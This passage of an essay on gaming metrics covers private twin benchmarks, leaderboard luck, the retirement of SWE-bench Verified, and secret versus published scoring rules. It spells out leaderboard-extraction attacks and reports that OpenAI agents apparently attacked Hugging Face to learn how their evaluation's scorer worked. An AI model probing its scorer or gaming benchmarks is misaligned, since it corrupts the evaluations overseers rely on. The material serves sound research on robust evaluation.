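AI developers face the same problem as the Texas officials, with the added difficulty that the test questions may be in a language model's training data. One solution is a *private twin*, a new test that imitates a public one as closely as possible but which developers have never seen. If a model does much worse on the twin, it has probably memorised questions from the public test or become too closely adapted to them.

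Hugh Zhang and colleagues built such a twin in 2024 for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Their set, GSM1k, has about 1,200 new problems written by people and matched to the originals on features such as how many steps a solution needs and how many people solve them. Some families of models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the text of the old questions tended to lose more, which points to memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. A public score can therefore be inflated for some participants and accurate for others, which makes the ranking wrong as well as the inflated scores.

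Two earlier studies found less trouble than many researchers had expected. In competitions on the website Kaggle, participants can submit many entries and see a public score for each, but the final ranking depends on a private score, calculated from data they have not seen. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This shows that a test can remain reliable after a great deal of repeated use. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the prizes depended on the private score, so participants had no incentive to raise only the public one.

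The second study is a better test of a rewarded metric. For most of the 2010s, researchers built their reputations on their programs' accuracy at labelling pictures in a collection called ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs stayed in nearly the same order, and each improvement on the old test went with a slightly larger improvement on the new one. If researchers had merely been adapting their programs to the old pictures, later improvements should have carried over less and less. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new pictures were a little harder.

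The ImageNet result shows that a single drop in scores is not enough to infer gaming, since an innocent difference in difficulty can cause a large drop. It also shows that a metric can remain informative after years of competition. It is uncertain how far this applies to current language models, because the image programs were trained on a separate set of pictures, whereas language models are trained on much of the internet, where people post and discuss test questions.

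### Scores that are high because of luck

Comparisons with a private twin must also account for luck. The model at the top of a leaderboard tends to score lower on any new test, a case of regressional failure that statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Suppose ten models would each solve 75 per cent of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark uses 500 of them. If the models' successes were independent, the best of the ten would score 78 per cent on average, even though no one had gamed the benchmark.

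A developer can exploit this luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two anonymous models, let some developers do this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites that study as evidence that selective reporting has distorted comparisons between models.

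If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. When the variants really differ, choosing the best one is a sensible way to develop a product, and users benefit. The problem arises when a developer uses the same votes to choose the variant and to advertise it. Collecting new votes on the chosen variant would remove most of the exaggeration due to luck.

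*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much ordinary leaderboards overstate the leading score even when nobody reports selectively. The method simulates picking a leader by drawing a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on that sample and recording how much better the winner did there than on the full set. It repeats this 5,000 times, averages the differences and scales the average down, because luck affects scores more on a smaller sample than on the full benchmark. The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score.

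| Benchmark | Tasks | Leading score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 79.81 | 79.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.20 | 78.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 44.30 | 43.43 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.00 | 65.93 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.78 | 82.93 |

These are five of the 14 benchmarks in the study. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, is the most informative because small differences on it have attracted much attention. In the February 2026 snapshot, two systems shared first place and 13 of the 173 systems were too close to separate. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, but seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points, which makes them poor evidence that the new leader was better than the old one.

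To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the leader on one half and scored it on the other. Across the benchmarks, the average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after it. In a simulation where they knew the true scores, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. They warn that the correction can overshoot when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

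The winner's curse affects private tests too, because it comes from the limited number of tasks, whether or not anyone has seen them. If the leader of SWE-bench Verified scores one point lower on a matching private test, that is therefore very little evidence that the public score was gamed. Halving the overstatement caused by the winner's curse takes about four times as many tasks. Correcting for it does not remove the effects of memorised questions or selective submission, so a leading score can still be much too high after the correction.

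### Withdrawing a benchmark

Comparisons can show that a score is too high, but deciding to abandon a benchmark may also require examining its questions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and declared that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder covered the decision in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

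OpenAI gave two reasons: leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks were faulty. OpenAI had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that the checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. The rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, since problems that models often fail are more likely to have faulty checks. But 82 problems are 16 per cent of the total, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark might score as low as 84 per cent.

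The two faults make each other worse. A faulty check lowers the score of a model that solves the tasks itself, while a model that has memorised the expected solution can still pass. As scores approach the highest level that models can reach without memorisation, memory may account for more of the remaining differences between them. An old benchmark can therefore stop being informative even if the average score is not much inflated. By then a small lead is weak evidence of skill, and developers who keep competing for it are misdirecting their effort.

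A developer that withdraws a benchmark also has an interest in the outcome, since it may be scoring badly on that benchmark or prefer one where it scores well. An audit that publishes its criteria and the faulty problems lets others check the decision. In this case Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

### When the unrewarded measure becomes a target

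The unrewarded measure is a proxy too. The NAEP is a good test of reading and mathematics, but it does not measure curiosity or whether pupils will enjoy reading as adults. If schools neglect something that neither test covers, the two trends will match and the loss will go unnoticed. A private twin has this weakness to a greater degree, because its builders imitate the original on purpose. It can show that a model has memorised the public questions, but not that solving such questions is useful.

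Kearns makes the related point that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics test. He suggests that combining many flawed benchmarks should give a better estimate of that ability, but averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. Kearns himself found that when researchers extracted a general ability from many benchmark results, it was largely a proxy for the model's size.

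The comparison with the unrewarded measure can also be wrong in either direction. It understates the inflation if drilling for the state test helps pupils a little on the national one, and overstates it if schools have taught well in areas that the national test leaves out. A designer who isn't sure which error is more likely should look for a second unrewarded measure with different weaknesses, such as a sample of pupils' essays or their results at the next school.

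Someone may eventually base decisions on the better measure, and it then becomes rewarded too. In the job-training programme, the government replaced results on the day of leaving with results three months later, which gave agencies a reason to keep trainees in work until that date. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book with the same title as the earlier paper, describes some evidence that agencies offered "quick fixes" such as transport allowances. These helped people keep a job until the agency had recorded it, but used resources that might have raised their earnings for longer.

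Later measurement also seems to have encouraged agencies to offer more intensive training of the kind that raises long-term earnings. But the government stopped rewarding agencies for keeping costs down at the same time, and they offset this benefit by moving people into the long classroom courses that produced the smallest gains. Turning an unrewarded measure into a metric may therefore still help, but the designer needs a new unrewarded measure to find out whether it did.

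The NAEP has some protection against this because it tests a sample of pupils, gives each of them only some of the questions and publishes no scores for individual schools, so a school would gain nothing by drilling its pupils for it. Without school scores, however, the results could show that Texas scores were inflated but not which schools had inflated them. The protection is also incomplete because politicians cite state averages as proof that their policies work. Klein and colleagues recommend that states run such audit tests periodically, and use one set of measures for decisions about pupils and another for decisions about teachers and schools.

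## Deciding what participants are shown

The NAEP is hard to game partly because schools see so little of it. The designer of a rewarded metric can also withhold information, and has to decide whether to publish the test items and the rule that turns performance into reward, and how precisely and how soon to report results. Withholding information usually makes gaming harder, but participants who want to improve need to know what counts and how they are doing.

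### Publishing the rule or only its aims

Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus their examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) discusses his idea alongside the U.S. News ranking of American law schools, which uses a formula with published weights. Some schools have cut their full-time intake to raise its median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate. If the magazine published only its aims, such tricks would be riskier, but a school that sincerely wanted to improve would also find it harder to decide between hiring teachers and expanding its careers office.

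Ederer and colleagues worked out when a hidden rule does better than a disclosed one. In their model, a participant divides effort between two tasks and finds one easier. The designer can measure both tasks and wants a balance between them, but doesn't know which one the participant finds easier.

Suppose a teacher teaches reading and mathematics, and a unit of work on one subject is 1.25 times as hard for them as a unit on the other. If the school pays 5 per unit in both subjects, the teacher does 5 units of the easier one and none of the harder one. Paying more for the harder subject would correct this, but the school doesn't know which subject the teacher finds harder. Letting teachers choose between two pay scales doesn't help, because a teacher who finds mathematics easier will pick the scale that pays more for mathematics.

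Now suppose the school announces that a coin toss at the end of the year will decide which subject pays 10 per unit, and the other will pay nothing. The table uses the formulas of Ederer and colleagues, where r is again aversion to risk.

| Teacher's attitude to risk | Units of easier subject | Units of harder subject | Pay, depending on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (r = 0) | 5 | 0 | 50 or 0 |
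| Mildly averse (r = 0.01) | 3.22 | 0.98 | 32 or 10 |
| Strongly averse (r = 0.04) | 2.29 | 1.73 | 23 or 17 |

Each unit still earns 5 on average, so a teacher who is indifferent to risk behaves as before, but one who dislikes risk works on both subjects to reduce it.

The school has to compensate teachers for the remaining risk, which comes partly from the coin and partly from luck in the tests. Basing pay on one test at 10 per unit, instead of two at 5 per unit, doubles the variance that this luck adds to pay (if luck in the two tests is unrelated), because good luck in one test can no longer offset bad luck in the other.

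Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better than an opaque one if the designer knows which task the participant finds easier, if the participant isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks under an opaque scheme, or if the designer's need for balance is weaker than the participant's preference between the tasks. Even when none of these holds, the risk that opacity imposes on the participant may outweigh its benefit. If balance matters enough to the designer, an opaque scheme is better when the participant only slightly prefers one task, when the participant is very risk-averse and the measurements are precise, or when luck has little effect on the measurements or affects both almost equally.

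They compare only schemes in which pay rises in a straight line with each measurement. A designer free to use any formula, however complicated, could do better by publishing one. Their defence of the coin is that people can understand it.

The coin stops a teacher from neglecting one subject, but not from drilling. If drilling raises the score in both subjects, a cautious teacher can guard against either result by drilling for both tests. The coin is also unlikely to help with AI systems, because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and a model trained this way resembles the teacher in the first row.

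In an earlier draft, *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (2009), Ederer, Holden and Meyer also let the designer choose which task to reward after seeing the results. A designer who wants to save money will choose the task with the weaker result, so the participant has an extra reason to work on whatever they have neglected.

### When participants try to work out a hidden rule

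Participants who can't read the rule will try to infer it. In Germany, campaigners collected people's credit reports to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the national credit-scoring company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

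If participants infer the rule slightly wrongly, the designer can lose as well. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error rate when the designer hides a rule minus the error rate when the designer publishes it. The earlier lender example shows how a small mistake can grow. The lender wants to accept everyone with an honest credit score of at least 50, and sets the threshold at 70 because applicants can add up to 20 points. If the lender publishes the threshold, every deserving applicant reaches it.

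Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 70 secret, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 66. Those with honest scores between 50 and 66 raise them to 66, those between 66 and 70 leave theirs alone, and the lender rejects them all. If the honest scores of deserving applicants are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the lender loses 40 per cent of them because of a four-point mistake. Overestimating the threshold does less damage. If applicants believe it is 74, only those between 50 and 54 give up, and the lender loses 8 per cent.

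Ghalme and colleagues simulated such responses with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each applicant had 4,096 examples. With the smallest samples, the hidden rule rejected about half of the deserving applicants whom the published rule would have accepted.

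People with few contacts see few examples, so they suffer most. In one case, based on Prosper's social network, a user would have qualified for a loan with her original application. But the lender had refused nearly all her contacts, and she changed the application to fit a mistaken idea of the lender's rule and lost the loan.

The price of opacity can also be negative, because applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the lender's. In the simulation, the lender hides its rule but sets it as if everyone knew it. If the lender in the example had known that applicants were aiming for 66, it could have lowered the threshold to 66 and accepted all the deserving applicants, along with a few undeserving ones. A designer who hides a rule therefore needs to find out what participants believe about it.

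A designer can also publish part of a rule. A technology firm might tell job candidates that interviewers will ask about lists and binary trees, but not reveal the questions. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, show that a designer sometimes makes better decisions by releasing only some information rather than all of it.

In one of their examples, scaled to a 200-point test, candidates' honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200. Those with an honest score of at least 190 are qualified, and the pass mark is 200. Each point gained by gaming uses up 1 per cent of the value of passing. If the firm publishes the pass mark, everyone with an honest score above 100 games the test to reach 200, and only 55 per cent of decisions are correct.

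Suppose candidates instead know only that the pass mark is either 180 or 200, and think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 180. Raising a score from 180 to 200 would then add only 10 percentage points to the chance of passing, which is worth at most 10 points of gaming. Only candidates who start above 190 make the effort to reach 200, and all the decisions are correct.

Saying too little can also cause errors. If candidates had at first given a 50 per cent chance to a pass mark of 100, those between 190 and 195 would have thought the last few points not worth the effort. The firm could have changed their minds by announcing that the pass mark was not 100.

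However, the perfect accuracy depends on a false belief. Candidates between 90 and 180, who make up 45 per cent of the total, game their way to 180 and fail. Next year's candidates will probably hear about this, and the belief will then change.

### Publishing test items or keeping them private

In the two-activity example, drilling works because the school knows what kind of questions to expect. Suppose the designer adds a private test on which drilling cannot raise scores, and gives the public test a weight of ρ and the private test a weight of 1 − ρ.

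public score = 3 × teaching + 4 × drilling

private score = 3 × teaching

M = 3 × teaching + 4ρ × drilling

One unit of drilling now adds 4ρ to the metric instead of 4. The share of attainable net welfare, cos²θ, becomes

9 / (9 + 16ρ²)

| Public weight ρ | Best s | Teaching | Drilling | M | W | Share of attainable net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 9 | 3.24 | 36% |
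| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 9 | 6.23 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 2.80 | 0.75 | 9 | 8.40 | 93% |

The designer gains in two ways. Drilling is rewarded less relative to teaching, so it becomes worthwhile to offer a stronger reward, which leads to more teaching. The overall score is 9 in every row, so a designer who looked only at the score would not notice that pupils were learning more than twice as much.

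All of this assumes that nobody can game the private test. If teachers learn enough about it for drilling to raise the private score half as much as the public one, a public weight of 0.2 works like one of 0.6. The attainable share then falls from 93 to 61 per cent, and the designer has to weaken the reward to get even that. If the whole test leaks and the designer leaves s at 0.93, net welfare is −2.5, worse than offering no reward. The stronger reward that a private test justifies does more harm if the test leaks.

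Secret metrics tend to become known. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that people infer what a secret metric covers by watching who receives rewards. Managers whose own success depends on the results may also reveal it. Secrecy works best for a metric the designer uses once and replaces, as exam boards do when they write new questions each year. Even then, pupils who know the usual types of question have an advantage.

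On these figures, a fully private test (ρ = 0) would be best, but the model leaves out what schools learn from public questions. Past papers show teachers what standard to aim for, and a pupil's wrong answers show what to teach next. Private questions are also expensive, because the designer can safely use each one only once or a few times. The designer can save them by giving the private test to a random half of schools each year and paying the others by the public test, without telling schools in advance which group they are in. A school that is indifferent to risk then behaves as if ρ were 0.5.

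Because the private test now counts towards the reward, the designer still needs an unrewarded measure, such as a private twin, to check whether the test has stayed secret.

### Announcing which topics the test will cover

Participants may also respond to secrecy by giving up. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this problem in 2006, comparing exam topics with the places where police check drivers' speed. If there are few police and nobody knows where they are, drivers may speed everywhere. Announcing the locations at least slows them down on those roads. If there are many police or the fines are high, secrecy is better because drivers slow down everywhere.

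Suppose a syllabus has 10 topics, the test has room for 3, and a pupil gains 10 for each tested topic they have learned. If the school announces the 3 topics, the pupil learns them as long as each takes less than 10 in effort. If the school keeps them secret, each of the 10 topics has a 30 per cent chance of appearing, so learning it is worth only 3 on average.

| Effort to learn a topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if secret |
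|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

Secrecy works better than announcement for pupils who learn easily, but worse for those who find learning hard. In a mixed class, pupils learn more on average under secrecy if more than 30 per cent of them learn easily, but the rest learn nothing. Doubling the reward would make secrecy work for everyone, because each topic would then be worth 6.

Ederer and colleagues point out that Lazear treats the number of topics a test can cover as fixed. A designer who can lengthen the test has less need to choose between the two policies. Announcing a topic is also very different from releasing the questions. Pupils who study fractions because they will be on the test still learn fractions, which they would not do by memorising the answers, as happened in Texarkana.

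### Reporting exact scores, bands or ranks

Scores can reveal information about a private test even if nobody leaks the questions. In a typical machine-learning competition, participants receive data without the correct answers. Each time they submit predictions, a public leaderboard shows how many were right. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe how to exploit these scores without knowing anything about the subject.

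1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50 per cent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these sets give.

Each set that beats 50 per cent by luck contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines this information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated a similar attack on a test of 1,000 questions, and the score rose from 50 to about 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions. The same method would still get half of any new questions wrong.

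Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse enough. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works whenever the rounding is finer than 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. With 4,000 questions, that is about 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle's rounding at the time was much finer, to five decimal places.

Publishing only ranks doesn't stop cheats from working out the answers if the ranks are exact. Zheng describes a cheat who submits the same answers from two accounts, except for one changed answer. Whichever account ranks higher has that answer right. By repeating this for each question, the cheat can eventually reach a perfect score. A leaderboard should therefore show participants with nearly equal scores as tied.

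Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, shows each participant only their best score so far. It updates that score only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, and rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step. The example below uses a step of 1 percentage point.

| Submission | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 70 |
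| 4 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 71 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 72 |

The participant can't tell that the second submission was better than the first and the third was worse. The random-guess attack depends on detecting such small differences. And each time a lucky guess raises the displayed score, the next guess needs more luck to beat it, so useful reports soon become rare.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true score of the participant's best submission, meaning its score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The largest error is at most of the order of

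(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm in the Ladder's guarantee, so it matters little. With 100,000 questions and a step of 3 points, their full formula gives an error of at most 8.5 points after 1,000 submissions and 9.9 points after a million, with at least 95 per cent probability. This is a worst case, and they also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n).

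Ignoring logarithms and constants, Zheng estimates that the guarantee requires about 1,000 questions for a leaderboard with a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of 1 point. If the designer chooses a smaller step than the number of questions can support, the leaderboard looks more precise but is easier to game.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new submission is really better. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. Zheng later found that participants could game the automatic version by repeatedly swapping two answers.

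The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. Zheng shows that the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so a participant with eight accounts can double the bound. For someone who opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder works like an ordinary leaderboard. A developer that tests many private variants of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, is in a similar position if it receives a separate score for each.

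The Ladder also protects only against adaptation to the particular questions on the test. It keeps the displayed score close to M as measured on unlimited questions, but does not reduce the gap between M and W. If drilling raises scores on every question of a certain type, the Ladder will accurately report the inflated score.

Honest participants lose information as well. Someone who makes three improvements of 0.3 points each may see no change and abandon a good approach. Competitors can check their work on the training data instead, but a school or hospital may have no substitute.

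The evidence for coarse reporting comes from leaderboards, where the main danger is participants using the reports to discover the answers. Reporting scores in bands can create a new reason for gaming if rewards depend on the band. Suppose the designer rewards schools for reaching a band that begins at 30 points. A school at 29 can get there with a quarter of a unit of drilling, while a school at 22 may see no point in trying. The designer therefore has to watch the schools just below each boundary.

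### Reporting at once or late

The random-guess attack needs many reports, so reporting less often is a simple defence. On a test of 4,000 questions, the attack adds about 1.2 points to the score after 12 reports and nearly 7 points after 365. A competition that reports monthly is therefore much less vulnerable than one that reports daily, even if it reports exact scores.

Kaggle limits how often participants can submit and shows them the final ranking only at the end. Many participants may not need such restraints. Blum and Hardt observe that someone who uses the public score only to check whether a new submission is clearly better than the last is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily. This would help explain why Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues later found so little overfitting on Kaggle.

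Delaying feedback does more harm to honest learning in a school. A teacher who finds out in July that the class never understood fractions can no longer help those pupils. Manheim similarly says that a year-end bonus may motivate people less than immediate feedback, and warns that slow feedback can leave them uncertain about what the designer expects.

The designer can avoid much of this harm by separating feedback from reward. Schools can get full, immediate results on practice questions that carry no reward, and a late, coarse result on the private questions that do. Teachers then learn what to work on without learning what the rewarded test contains. This works only if the practice questions cover the same skills as the private ones but resemble them less closely than Texas's old questions resembled its new ones.

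### What participants are entitled to know

People may object to a hidden metric even if it works well. Manheim discusses four ways to make a metric harder to game and the drawbacks of each.

| Method | How it hinders gaming | What participants may object to |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | They cannot aim at the details of the metric | Insiders and people who know earlier tests have an advantage |
| Randomisation | Effort spent on gaming one component may earn nothing | Equal work can earn unequal rewards, and the weights may not reflect what matters |
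| Diversification | They have to game several measures at once | The metric is harder to understand, and it is hard to know what to focus on |
| After-the-fact specification | The designer can discount a measure that someone has gamed | The designer can favour some people, and feedback comes late |

Diversification is the only one of the four that a designer can use while publishing everything. But it fails if the same trick works on every measure. Testing more subjects, for example, doesn't stop a school from changing pupils' answers, and it takes more time away from teaching.

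Specifying a metric after the fact gives the designer the most freedom, including the freedom to justify a decision already made. Manheim therefore recommends specifying only part of the metric this way, such as the weights, and explaining the procedure beforehand. Someone without a direct interest in the outcome should make the choice. Alternatively, the designer can commit in advance to a random draw at the end of the year, which prevents favouritism.

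Fairness and protection from gaming can be hardest to reconcile where both matter most. Manheim argues that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair, and that the law may require them to be transparent. He also argues that a metric needs more protection from gaming when the rewards are high or people cannot avoid taking part. A state examination that decides who graduates faces both demands, whereas a contestant who dislikes the rules of a Kaggle competition can leave.

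An examination can meet both demands fairly well, because pupils can know how they will be judged without seeing the questions beforehand. The exam board can publish the syllabus and marking criteria at the start of the year. After the exam, it can publish the questions and marked scripts so that pupils can challenge mistakes, provided it writes different questions for the next year.

A lender has a harder decision because it uses the same rule on every applicant. A refused applicant needs to know the reason to correct an error or improve their finances. One explanation reveals little about the rule, but applicants can pool thousands of them, as the campaigners in Germany tried to do with credit reports. A lender that explains its refusals should therefore expect applicants to work out the rule eventually, and choose one that would still be acceptable if they did.

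## Deciding how strongly the metric drives the reward

In the multitask model, a weak reward is best because participants waste effort on gaming. A designer who ignores that waste and wants only accurate decisions also has a reason to keep the reward weak. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that data can become less informative as decisions depend on them more. When this happens, the designer should commit in advance to giving the data less weight than will seem best once they arrive.

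### Using the data less than seems best

Suppose a college wants to match each scholarship to the applicant's academic preparation, W, but sees only a test score, M. Applicants differ in how much coaching they can get. Let G be the number of points an applicant would gain from coaching when the reward strength, s, is 1. A stronger reward leads to proportionally more coaching.

M = W + s × G

scholarship = s × M + a constant

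The constant cancels the average effect of coaching, so only the differences between applicants matter. If W and G are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared difference between scholarship and preparation is

error = (1 − s)² + s⁴

The first term arises because a weak rule responds too little to real differences in preparation. The second comes from rewarding coaching, and it grows fast because a stronger rule both produces more coaching and rewards each point of it more.

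| Reward strength s | Error | Due to information lost | Due to misusing the score | Best s if coaching stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In use, a strength of 1 is no better than giving everyone the same scholarship, although it looks perfect before the college rewards the score, when M equals W. At 0.68, the rule is the best one for the scores it produces, so the college would see no reason to change it. But 0.59 is better, because lowering the strength slightly from 0.68 makes the scores more informative while barely worsening how well the college uses them.

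Keeping to 0.59 is difficult because, once the scores are in, the college will find that each extra point indicates 0.74 points of preparation. If it broke its promise and used 0.74, that year's error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. But the next applicants would expect 0.74 and get more coaching, which would raise the error to 0.37.

Competition makes the commitment even harder. A small college has little influence on how much coaching applicants get, so it gains by using the scores fully, and so does every other college. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect decisions to be less accurate in more competitive markets. The same applies to banks that use credit scores. A large search engine can make the commitment more easily, because websites adapt to its rules in particular.

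The result depends on people differing in how much they game. If every applicant gained the same number of points from coaching, the college could subtract that number and lose nothing. The result also depends on what the designer values, because the energy that gets an applicant through a coaching course may help at college too. In the example, if G makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college is looking for, the college should use a stronger reward than the self-consistent one. The cost of coaching is a reason for a weaker reward, and any real learning from it is a reason for a stronger one.

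Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, find an exception in lending. When borrowers can only inflate an input by a fixed amount or leave it alone, and the input strongly predicts repayment, the lender may do best with a steeper rule than past data suggest. Every borrower then inflates the input, and the lender subtracts the same amount from all of them. The lender can't do this when borrowers choose how much to inflate and each extra step costs more than the last. In that case, the committed rule is numerically close to the self-consistent one.

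### Refitting the rule after participants respond

Many designers refit the rule whenever new data arrive instead of committing to one. If the college starts at a strength of 1 and refits every year, it will use 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65 and so on before settling at 0.68. In the fourth year, at 0.61, the error is almost as low as it can be. The college then moves away from that rule because refitting to that year's data gives a stronger one.

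Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020), distinguish a *stable* model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an *optimal* model, which has the lowest error once people have responded to it. In the college example, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal. Refitting can find only stable models, because each refit takes the latest behaviour as given.

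It may not find even those. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives a condition under which refitting settles at a single stable model:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the designer's loss, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change. Refitting is therefore safe when participants respond only slightly.

If coaching makes three times as much difference between applicants, so that G has a variance of 9, the college's rule ends up alternating between strengths of about 0.13 and 0.87. In the years at 0.87, the error is 5.2, about five times the error from ignoring the test. The college could instead settle at a strength of 0.40 by moving only halfway to each new estimate. Its error would then be 0.60, compared with 0.56 at the best strength of one third.

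In harder problems, a single stable model may not exist, or computing one may be intractable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a designer can get stability on average by drawing at random from a collection of models. But a stable collection can still be far from the best rule.

A designer who knows what gaming costs can avoid learning through failed rules. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, propose evaluating each candidate rule on the data it would produce, not on the original data. For each set of weights, the designer first calculates how participants would change their inputs and then measures the prediction error on the changed inputs. (This is the same Goodhart as in the law.)

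### Weighting several measures

A designer with several measures can also shift weight towards those that are hard to game. Suppose the college has a teacher's assessment as well as the test. Coaching cannot affect the assessment, but the assessment contains random error with a variance of 1. The test had no error before the reward was introduced, so an ordinary regression on data from that period would put all the weight on the test.

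| How the college sets the weights | Weight on test | Weight on assessment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits data from before the reward | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refits until stable | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Uses a combined score that must be right on average | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Commits to the best weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The combined score illustrates a result by Ball (2025). *Scoring Strategic Agents* considers an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that sees several features of a person and passes on only one score. The most accurate score gives some features less weight to discourage people from distorting them. It gives others more weight so that the score is right on average and the recipient can take it at face value.

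The college would therefore do better to see only the combined score. If it saw the two results separately, it could not resist giving the test more weight. Applicants would anticipate this, and the college would end up with the refitted weights. Hiding the separate results partly substitutes for a commitment that the college cannot make.

To choose such weights, the designer needs to know how easily participants can change each input. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured this in Kenya, where lenders use records of people's phone use to decide who gets a loan. Their app paid participants according to the phone use it recorded. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

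1. The researchers recorded phone use without any reward for changing it, and found which behaviours predicted characteristics such as income and intelligence.
2. They offered randomly chosen participants money for changing one behaviour, such as the number of calls they made in a week. The size of the response showed how costly each behaviour was to change.
3. They fitted a rule that gave the best predictions after allowing for those responses.
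4. They offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners, and compared the new rule with a standard one.

Participants found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. They had more trouble with complicated patterns, such as how much the length of their calls varied. People who described themselves as tech-savvy found manipulation easier, and this kind of difference between people causes the loss of information in the college example.

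The adjusted rule classified people more accurately than the standard one when money depended on the result. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of standard rules by 17 per cent on average and that of adjusted rules by 6 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that moving from secret rules to disclosed ones, with the designer adapting to each situation, would cost less than 8 per cent. (The 2020 draft gave larger losses from disclosure, of 23 and about 8 per cent, so the exact figures depend on the analysis.)

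This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers randomised the rewards and tested the rules on people who had a reason to game them. But how hard each behaviour is to change depends on the time and place. Varying one's pattern of calls was hard during the experiment, but it would become easy if someone wrote a program to fake it. A lender would need to repeat the measurements regularly and check whether larger loans lead people to try harder to game the rules than the experiment's payments did.

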